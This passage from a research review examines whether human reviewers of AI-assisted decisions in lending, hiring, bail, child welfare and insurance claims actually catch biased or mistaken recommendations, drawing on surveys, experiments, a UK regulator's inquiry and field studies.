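People can ask for a human in a survey without giving anything up. The British respondents could tick as many safeguards as they liked without having to accept a slower decision or a more expensive loan. Even the two choice experiments didn't attach a drawback to human involvement itself. Horvath's systems varied in cost, but those with more human input were no more expensive on average. An experiment could instead ask loan applicants whether they would wait an extra week for an employee to read their file.

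In a Quinnipiac University poll (2026), most Americans said they would still want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI were proven more accurate. The university's Brian O'Neill called this a desire for a "second opinion". But respondents may not have considered that a second opinion can do harm if the less accurate doctor overrules a correct AI diagnosis.

People probably imagine a careful reviewer. The Swiss survey's wording almost guarantees this, since its human "should always check the decision and intervene if necessary". It offered no option in which the human routinely approves decisions with little scrutiny. The job seekers in the focus groups likewise described someone who would understand an unusual career and explain a rejection. Reviewers in experimental vignettes often do less. The bank employee in the 2023 loan experiment checked only uncertain cases and made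 no difference to perceived fairness, while Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's official, who analysed every case in depth, made the procedure seem clearly fairer. People may want the same kind of review in surveys and experiments, but many vignettes don't include it.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The job seekers who barely minded that the human reviewer never saw rejected applications weren't insisting on careful review. Most respondents to the British survey also selected over-reliance by staff when it was listed as a possible concern, so people can imagine a poor reviewer when prompted. A survey could test the explanation by describing a careful reviewer to half its respondents and a hurried one to the other half.

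People's stated preferences also differ from what they will accept. On five-point scales, job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. People who need a job or a loan may apply whatever they think of the procedure, so a steady flow of applications doesn't show that a bank's customers find its decisions fair.

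### Where the respondents live

The surveys and choice experiments described here come from the UK, Switzerland and the United States. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, also found research concentrated in a few countries, though less so. The United States was the subject of 28.3% of the publications, followed by Germany with 9.6%, the UK with 9.2% and China with 8.4%. Japan, India and South Korea each had about 6%, and none of the eight countries listed is in Africa or Latin America. The review used English search terms, so it may have missed work in other languages.

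People might want a human reviewer less where they have more reason to distrust officials. Horvath's participants wanted less human involvement in parking permits when officials had more discretion, and some Black Americans preferred traffic cameras to a police force with few Black officers. Claimants who expect officials to ask for bribes might also want less human involvement in benefits decisions, but surveys of people in Britain and Switzerland can't show whether they do.

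## Experiments on whether reviewers correct biased or mistaken recommendations

People who ask for a human reviewer mostly imagine someone who will spot a bad decision and change it. To test whether reviewers do this, researchers give people recommendations with known flaws and compare their final decisions with a benchmark. If the task has a right answer, such as a student's actual test score, that answer is the benchmark. If it doesn't, researchers can use equally good candidates, so a consistent preference for one group must be bias.

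Many experiments include a group that decides without AI, which shows whether the recommendations changed people's decisions. To learn whether reviewers improved on the AI's decisions, researchers also need to know what the AI would have decided alone.

Suppose the bank's software unfairly marks down applicants with foreign degrees. The employee who reviews its refusals could fail these applicants in three ways:

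- Not noticing. He sees a score of 54, and nothing in the file looks odd.
- Noticing but deferring. He suspects that the score is unfair but lets it stand, perhaps because he thinks the bank wants it that way.
- Overriding in a biased way. He reverses refusals for applicants who remind him of himself and leaves the others.

The refusal letter would look the same whether the reviewer missed the problem, deferred to the recommendation, or made biased overrides, but the remedies differ. Figures on refusals by group might help a reviewer who hasn't noticed the problem. They do little for one who defers, since he needs permission to disagree. If his overrides are biased, giving him more freedom makes things worse, and somebody has to check his work. A reviewer can also override more or less at random, which adds errors without favouring anyone.

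### Professionals with a fair and a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested people who hire or lend for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, describe an experiment with three stages:

1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job. They also received a loan of 100 points, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back.
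2. The researchers trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality.
3. That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants, 12 times over. About a third had no AI, a third had the generic one and a third had the fair one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

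The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate and that relying on the fair one would not, according to their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

Participants hardly followed either system. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted that people would follow the fair AI more often, but found no difference. Participants also rated the two systems as equally fair afterwards.

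Without AI, participants choosing between a man and a woman who were otherwise alike picked the woman about 54% of the time, a statistically significant 4.2 percentage points above an even split. This preference disappeared with both the fair AI and the generic AI, but the generic AI also led male participants to prefer men.

Without AI, participants were also significantly less likely, by 3.5 points, to choose an applicant from the other country. The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI gave nationality no weight, but it didn't reduce German participants' bias against Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues don't establish why the fair AI would correct one bias and not the other. Each bias is only a few points, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

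The experiment also shows what participants lost by ignoring the advice. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the AI recommended.

| | No AI | Generic AI: chosen | Generic AI: recommended | Fair AI: chosen | Fair AI: recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid per 100 lent | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

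Participants without AI picked applicants no better than chance, and those with AI did no better than those without. The recommended applicants did better in every column, though the figures may overstate the AI's performance because the researchers never tested it on applicants outside its training data.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that oversight didn't prevent discrimination, which is true when the reviewers are compared with people who had no AI. Compared with the generic AI alone, the reviewers probably did reduce the bias against women, but only because they ignored most of its advice. They ignored its good advice just as readily, so they reduced the AI's influence without correcting its errors.

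Before they started, participants stated which types of applicant they favoured, and these preferences predicted many of their choices. The preferences had about the same influence with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. This is evidence against the worry that prejudiced reviewers could discriminate more precisely by using a neutral system as a baseline, but it also means that a neutral system didn't restrain them. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says in its summary that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, in line with their discriminatory preferences.

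### What the professionals said about their employers

Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the participants, whose answers suggest that when people in real offices defer, it is often to their employer. When the interviewer explained how the discriminatory AI worked, some said that whether they accepted its advice would depend on company policy. One German participant asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The interviewees generally put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines.

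A reviewer who thinks this way might notice that the software turns away a group of applicants but let the refusals stand because he believes they suit the bank. Training him to spot bias wouldn't help much. The participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. A bank can easily provide the guidance, but feedback is harder because the bank rarely learns whether someone it refused would have repaid.

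These answers come from 13 volunteers describing what they would do, so they can't show how common the attitude is. Self-reports were also unreliable in the main experiment, where participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than other participants to have followed it.

### The power to adjust a prediction

Everyone in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could reject the advice, but *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) varied participants' power to do so. The 292 participants, mostly students at a technical university in Zurich, read short profiles of American school students, covering things like family background and favourite subject, and predicted how each student had ranked in a maths test. They chose whether to get each set of predictions from a statistical model or another person. The two sources gave almost identical predictions, and participants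 knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

Some participants had to submit the prediction they received, while the rest could change it first. The table shows how being able to change the prediction affected participants' choices and results.

| | Could not adjust | Could adjust | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm over a person | 66% | 73% | p = 0.01 |
| Confidence in their predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 | p = 0.008 |
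| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 | p = 0.04 |

The power to adjust raised use of the algorithm by 7 percentage points and made people more confident, but it also made their predictions slightly worse, by about 3% of the average error. All three differences are statistically significant (p < 0.05). The loss of accuracy is small, but if the reviewer's purpose is to catch mistakes, even unchanged accuracy would be a failure, because review should have improved the predictions.

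Participants changed 63% of the predictions, and the average change was 11 percentiles. Sele and Chugunova counted the worst quarter of the predictions, those off by at least 26 percentiles, as large errors. By the earlier formula, if a quarter of outputs are wrong, review reduces errors only when the reviewer corrects wrong outputs at more than three times the rate at which he spoils right ones. These participants didn't even intervene more often on the large errors. They adjusted 60% of them and 64% of the rest, a significant difference, and when they did adjust a large error, they changed it by less.

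The reviewers had little chance of doing better, because they saw only the information the model had used. A prediction is badly wrong when a student's result doesn't match their profile, and nothing in the profile would reveal the mismatch. So the reviewers mostly failed to notice the errors, and the adjustments they made were close to random. An employee who has an applicant's proof of a bank error is better able to correct a mistake.

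The source of the advice made less difference. Participants were equally likely to adjust predictions from the algorithm and from a person, but they made significantly larger adjustments to a person's. Their final predictions were off by an average of 18.3 percentiles with the algorithm's advice and 17.7 with a person's, a difference that could be due to chance.

Yet when asked whether a human should always monitor algorithms that make important decisions, participants gave an average rating of 75 out of 100. They had received no feedback on their own accuracy, so they could not know that their monitoring hadn't helped.

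### Hiring with a biased language model

People followed AI far more closely in a University of Washington experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 Americans to screen résumés for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each task had five male candidates: two white, two from one other racial group, and one who clearly lacked the qualifications. Other participants had checked that the first four were about equally qualified. Reviewers had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview, so unless they picked the unqualified one, they had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

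The recommendations came from a simulated AI whose bias the researchers controlled. They based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés, and also tested a bias of equal size in the opposite direction. In the severe versions, the AI recommended only white candidates or only candidates from the other group. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| The AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often reviewers did |
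|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

With all four biased versions of the AI, reviewers' choices differed significantly from those made without AI. Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between the reviewers' choices and the AI's under moderate bias, the level closest to that of real systems. Under severe bias, the reviewers departed significantly from the AI's recommendations but removed only about a fifth of the bias. Their choices were roughly 40 points from an even split, compared with 50 for the AI. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs, though moderate bias produced less consistent differences.

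These people began with no detectable racial preference, so prejudice that the AI merely encouraged can't explain the results. Most probably didn't notice the AI's bias. HR Dive quotes Kyra Wilson, the lead author, as saying that unless the bias was obvious, "people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". Following a recommendation also looks harmless when two candidates are equally good, and only someone who compares many such decisions can see that they all went the same way.

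Even participants who said the recommendations were poor became about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4% when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against them. People may recognise and resist a familiar kind of discrimination but miss an unfamiliar one. This explanation needs a separate test, because the analyses were exploratory and participants gave their opinions of the AI only after screening the résumés.

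Taking an implicit association test before screening the résumés showed some promise as a simple remedy. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Half the participants took it before screening and half afterwards, and those who took it first tended to choose in a less stereotyped way, with shifts of about 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices, so any benefit probably came from being reminded of stereotypes.

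### Why one group ignored the AI and another copied it

Gaudeul's participants followed strong advice 55% of the time, while Wilson's matched a moderately biased AI almost exactly. The tasks partly explain the difference. Wilson's candidates were equally qualified by design, so participants could easily use the AI's recommendation to choose between them. Gaudeul's applicants differed in age, income, education and interview score, which gave participants their own reasons for choosing. They had also just stated which of these characteristics mattered to them, and they saw the AI's preferences in the same format.

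The warning about discrimination may also have mattered, because Gaudeul's participants knew that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account, whereas Wilson's believed that the researchers were studying efficiency and agreement between people and AI. However, Gaudeul's participants didn't follow the generic AI less than the fair one, as would be expected if the warning had influenced them.

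The timing of the AI's advice may also matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in a simulated automated process and showed them the AI's advice either before or after they gave their own judgment. Wrong advice affected their judgments, particularly when they saw it first. This supports having the bank employee record a view before he sees the score, though it wouldn't help if he then changed his view to match.

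### Selective adherence

Reviewers can follow good and bad advice at similar overall rates and still treat groups differently. They may follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned, which is called selective adherence. For example, the bank employee might accept a low score for a young man without question but look for mistakes when a middle-aged doctor gets the same score. Each decision may seem defensible, and the software may be neutral, but the employee checks the young man's score less carefully.

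In an early experiment, *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to be arrested again or miss their court date if released before trial. All the workers saw each defendant's race. In one of the two conditions, they also saw a prediction from a risk assessment tool that didn't use race. The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so the researchers knew whether each had been arrested again or missed court.

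Green and Chen measured the tool's influence by comparing three numbers for each defendant: the average estimate *c* from people without the tool, the average estimate *t* from people with it, and the tool's prediction *r*.

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

If people estimate a 30% risk on their own, the tool predicts 50%, and people who see the prediction estimate 40%, the tool's influence is 10/20, or 0.5, because the estimate moved half of the way towards the prediction. An influence of 0 means people ignored the tool, and 1 means they adopted its prediction.

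When the tool predicted a higher risk than participants would have estimated themselves, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the tool's prediction for Black defendants. Differences in both how they deferred to the tool and how they overrode it therefore disadvantaged Black defendants, and an audit of the tool alone would have missed this.

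Participants with the tool still made less accurate predictions than the tool did, and the more confident they were, the worse they tended to do. Green and Chen's second paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, extended the work to lending and tested several ways of presenting the advice. Some improved performance, but with all of them people misjudged the tool's accuracy, did not rely on it more when it performed better, and used it in biased ways.

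Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested selective adherence. Participants assessed a teacher's performance after receiving a prediction that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. In the first of three studies, people were no more inclined to follow the prediction if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. In the second, the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction again made no significant difference, which suggests that the problem lies in how people use advice generally.

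The third study repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If so, organisations can reduce selective adherence, though perhaps only while memory of the scandal is fresh. Professional training might also explain the result, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

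### Experiments in which review worked better

Reviewers did better when the task was to check documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, reviewers checked whether debt cases met seven legal requirements. One of the hardest to check was whether the debt was too old to pursue. Reviewers alone were right 78% of the time, the AI alone 88%, and reviewers using the AI 87%. On six of the requirements, the AI alone was one to three percentage points more accurate than reviewers using it. On the seventh, whether the request matched the original complaint, reviewers using the AI scored 93%, the AI alone 91%, and reviewers alone 90%.

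When the AI was wrong, reviewers who saw its advice tended to be right slightly less often than reviewers who hadn't. But the gain from correct advice was much larger. Access to documents may have helped, because a reviewer who doubts the AI can look up the date of the last payment. Sele and Chugunova's participants had nothing to look up. Even so, a court that cared only about accuracy would find little in these figures to justify the reviewer's time on most of the requirements.

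There is also evidence that recruiters can make AI recommendations fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored how equally a recruiting process treated women and men, with higher scores meaning more equal treatment. The score was at most 0.699 for the AI's recommendations alone, 0.791 for the candidates recruiters picked from those recommendations, and 0.813 when recruiters skipped the recommendations and searched by hand. It was highest when recruiters looked at the recommendations and then searched by hand.

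That result contradicts any general claim that reviewers pass on an AI's bias. Recruiters who skip recommendations may differ in other ways from those who use them, so the result is weaker evidence about causes than a randomised experiment. But it suggests that it matters in practice whether reviewers can add to a list or only approve it. Wilson's participants, by contrast, could consider only the five résumés they were given.

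### How far the results carry over to professional work

Most of these experiments used people who don't make such decisions for a living. Green and Chen warn that judges may behave differently from Mechanical Turk workers. Wilson's participants picked the clearly unqualified candidate in 15% of the original tasks, so some of them were probably paying little attention. The researchers excluded those tasks. However, participants with hiring experience were no better at resisting the AI's bias than those without it.

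Using professionals doesn't make a task realistic. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's workshops objected that income had little relevance to hiring, and education little relevance to lending. In interviews, some wanted a CV or more information about an applicant's circumstances. The "job" was adding up numbers, and each participant's bonus was worth a few euros. Their failure to beat random choice is therefore weak evidence of how well they choose at work. Their reluctance to rely on the fair AI may be more typical, since 55% often used decision support systems in their jobs.

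Expertise could improve or worsen reviewers' decisions. An experienced lender may recognise an error that a student would miss. But Sele and Chugunova point out that experts tend to rely less on advice, which makes them less accurate when the advice is good. Professionals also face pressures that the experiments mostly leave out, such as a queue of files, a manager who wants consistency, and an applicant who may complain. Some of these would encourage care and others would encourage accepting recommendations unchecked. Only data on judges and caseworkers at work can show which have the stronger effect.

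The main reason to have a reviewer is that he may know things the software doesn't, yet in most of these experiments the reviewer saw little or nothing that the AI couldn't have used. This is their most important omission. They show that people are poor at improving on an AI's judgment of the same facts, and that they can pass on its bias or add their own. How often an employee would act on a payslip or a phone call that contradicts the score is still untested. Researchers could test it by putting such evidence in some of the files, keeping it from the AI, and counting how many reviewers use it and for which applicants.

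## Observation of human review in deployed systems

Human review varies widely between workplaces. Child welfare staff in Pennsylvania often decided correctly when their software showed them a wrong score, while doctors at an American insurer rejected claims in about a second each.

### Red, amber and green candidates

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers told the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), how they used software to sort job applicants. Most believed that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. The ICO disagreed, because the evidence indicated that in practice these employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions, and that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates who scored near the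 bottom.

In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see every mark and every candidate's answers, and she has been trained to review them all. She concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though she clicked the button to reject them.

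On paper, the manager controls the whole process, because she has the same authority and sees the same screen for every candidate. But she controls a particular decision only if something in the candidate's file could change her mind. She will notice if a green candidate's answers are poor and can reject him, but she won't find out if a red candidate's answers are excellent. Her review can therefore catch only the ratings that are too high. If the tool unfairly marks down applicants who write in a second language, most of them will be rated red, so the manager could treat every green candidate fairly and still leave the tool's bias intact.

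The ICO contrasts her with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile, answers and CV before deciding. Employers bought the software to save the time this takes. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that gets about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. If a recruiter spent five minutes on each application, the work would take 833 hours, or about 21 weeks full-time.

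These employers didn't think they were making automated decisions, so they hadn't introduced the safeguards the law requires for such decisions. Many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. But most of the privacy notices the ICO saw were too vague for candidates to learn what the software did, so a candidate rated red might not know there was anything to contest.

The main finding of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, the summary of the inquiry, is that many employers are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. The inquiry was neither an audit nor an investigation, and the ICO doesn't say how many of the 30 employers had this problem. The employers had volunteered and may be more careful than others, in which case the problem is worse elsewhere. The ICO studied processes rather than outcomes, so its findings don't show whether the rejected candidates would have done the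 jobs well.

The inquiry gives a reason to distrust what organisations say about their own oversight. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight at all. The manager who glances at the reds could honestly have said that she checks outputs, so the 84% may include checks as cursory as hers.

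### Child welfare staff and a faulty score

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives thousands of calls a year from people worried about a child. Staff decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses records on the family to produce a score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases it displays a "mandatory" flag, and staff then need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

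The county later discovered that a technical fault had been corrupting some of the tool's inputs, often by returning zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. For calls up to December 2017, they recalculated the score staff should have seen and compared it with the displayed score. If staff simply followed the displayed score, two families with the same displayed score would be equally likely to get a visit, whatever their correct scores.

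Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated, compared with about 30% of the others. Where the correct score would have triggered a mandatory flag, staff investigated at much the same rate however low the displayed score was. Investigators also found more need when they visited families whose risk had been understated, opening a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that score range.

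Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families with a mandatory flag. When the flag was a mistake, they overrode it more often but still investigated 57% of the families. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the main reason for these results is that staff still had information from the call and the county's original records, where the family's history was correct. Staff had also learned the job before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired afterwards would do as well, and this will matter more as experienced staff retire. The study's benchmark was the tool's own corrected score, so the results show that staff could recover what the tool would have shown them, but not that they could tell when a properly working tool was wrong.

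### Staff and the racial gap

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the same tool. They compared staff decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more, without staff judgment. That policy would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the staff's decisions was 9 points.

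The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the whole analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table shows the share of children investigated, based on the corrected data.

| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
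| Tool alone, mandatory flags only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

With the cut-off at 15, following the tool would have meant investigating far more children than staff did, which slightly biases the first comparison against the tool. But the main result still held, because even a policy of investigating only the mandatory cases would have left a wider gap than the staff's decisions.

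The last row shows, however, that the staff's gap was almost the same before the county started using the tool. The staff stopped the tool from widening the gap, and the "reduction" is relative to a policy that the county never adopted and says it never would.

Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed 13 of the county's staff in 2021. Staff said they weighed the whole referral and adjusted for the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, describes a worker who checked a family's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant. Old contact with police and welfare agencies raises a family's score, so a worker who discounts it will often estimate a lower risk than the tool does for the families those agencies have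 watched most closely.

A narrower gap isn't necessarily fairer, since children in one group may be in more danger. Knowing whether staff were also more accurate than the tool would help, but the two analyses conflict. The tool alone was right 4.5 points more often than staff with the tool in the original data, but 2 points less often in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way.

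### Later studies of child welfare

These studies describe decisions made between 2015 and 2018. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses Allegheny's records from 2010 to 2019 to compare staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced. The racial gap in investigations shrank by 3.3 points, from about 11. The gap in how often children were removed from home within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or roughly half. False alarms and missed cases became less common for both Black and white children. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so they have an interest in the results.

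The improvement was concentrated among the highest-risk families, where the default was to investigate and a supervisor had to approve any exception. Cheng's comparison suggests that staff were needed alongside the tool. This one complicates the case for discretion, because it suggests that the tool helped staff most where it was hardest to overrule.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in another American county. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) let teams of social workers see a family's risk score in a randomly chosen subset of 4,681 cases. The teams didn't have to look at the score or follow it, but they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

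Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score gave them a quick summary of a family's history, which left them more time to ask what had changed. Gaps in harm between ethnic and income groups roughly halved, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance, and only 4% of the children were Black.

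The trial shows only that a score improved people's decisions. It is less certain that the people improved on the score, because the law didn't allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated that the algorithm alone would probably have done worse than the teams.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Hospital records exist for every child in that trial, whether or not anyone investigated the family. Most overrides can't be checked against records like these. A bank rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a judge who jails a defendant before trial can't learn whether the defendant would have turned up in court.

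This makes overrides hard to evaluate and also affects how people decide. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that judges' and lenders' mistakes are visible only when they were lenient, which may make them harsher.

Sometimes it is possible to observe later how the rejected option would have turned out. Carrier Management (2015) reported on a study of companies that tested job applicants and rated them by colour, with green the best. Managers sometimes hired a yellow applicant when greens were available. Some of those greens later got other jobs at the company, and they stayed about 8% longer than the yellows chosen over them. The more often managers departed from the test, the sooner their recruits left. The comparison between greens and yellows leaves out green applicants who were never hired.

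Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a more general method for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges see a risk score and a recommendation but may ignore both. "Misconduct" means that a released defendant misses a court date or gets arrested again. With invented numbers, the method goes like this:

1. A judge releases 70% of defendants, and 16% of those commit misconduct.
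2. Suppose the algorithm also released 70%, choosing those with the lowest scores. Fixing the release rate matters because a judge can always reduce misconduct by jailing more people, which takes no skill.
3. The researchers need the misconduct rate for the algorithm's 70%, but judges jailed some of these people, so their outcomes are missing.
4. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of low-scoring defendants. Judges who release 80% of them see 12% misconduct, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 14%.
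5. The difference is the effect of the judge's discretion:

effect = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's estimated rate = 16% − 14% = 2 points

A positive number means the judge's choices made the decisions less accurate. A judge who ranks people as the algorithm does, and departs from its recommendations only because she prefers to release more of them, scores zero.

The estimated share of judges who do worse than the algorithm depends mostly on the extrapolation. Without it, one could only assume that all the jailed defendants would have behaved, or that none would. The share could then be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

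### What judges add

By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm on real cases from before the pandemic. Discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges were no more experienced than their colleagues, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent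 crime while on release.

These results are strong evidence against the assumption that a person with extra information will improve a decision. All the judges had that information, and it distracted most of them. But the comparison is fair only if preventing misconduct is the judge's sole legitimate aim, as it is under that city's law.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to risk scores in sentencing but systematically departed from the recommendations, and that the scores led to no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. A 2019 version of the paper reports that one such departure was leniency toward young defendants, whose risk of reoffending is high. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

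Those overrides look like errors if judged as predictions, but they may be right as sentences, because many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young offenders. Researchers can use data to estimate any harm caused by the judges' leniency, but whether the leniency justified that harm is a moral question.

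Judges also respond to who will take the blame. In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges had already long seen whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk line. Albright attributes this to judges now being able to blame the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime.

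This helps explain why a reviewer might follow advice he privately doubts. In Kentucky the advice was lenient, so following it kept people out of jail. A bank employee gets the same protection for refusing an application when the software recommends it.

The protection didn't reach everyone equally. Albright's slides on the study report that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same level of risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier work by Albright that found the racial gap also widened because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more. Where a defendant was arrested would therefore have mattered even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike. In Allegheny, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff applied the tool's mandatory flags more readily to Black children.

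### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Cigna's system, PxDx, compared the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. If they didn't match, the system queued the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off on the denial.

According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. A former Cigna doctor said staff could submit 50 denials in about ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

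Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool without AI, covered common and relatively cheap procedures, and checked claims only after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. The last point is fair, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. That ruling means only that the surviving claims were plausible enough to pursue.

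The review times don't show how many of the denials were wrong. The list of codes may have been right about most routine tests, in which case slower reviews would have changed few results. But doctors could not have considered anything about the patient in 1.2 seconds, so their sign-off did not protect patients who had an unusual reason for needing a test. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so most mistaken denials would probably have stood.

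### What separates good review from bad

| Reviewer | Information beyond the output | Time | Discretion and incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny's staff | The call and the county's full records | Enough to look things up | Free to disagree, but a supervisor had to approve ignoring a mandatory flag |
| Bail judges | Charges, health, finances, officers' notes | Often minutes | Free to disagree, but open to blame mainly for releases |
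| The ICO's hiring manager | Candidates' answers | Too little to read them all | Free to disagree, with little reason to open a red file |
| Cigna's doctors | Patients' files, which they didn't open | 1.2 seconds on average | Able to stop a denial, but employed by the company that saved money from it |

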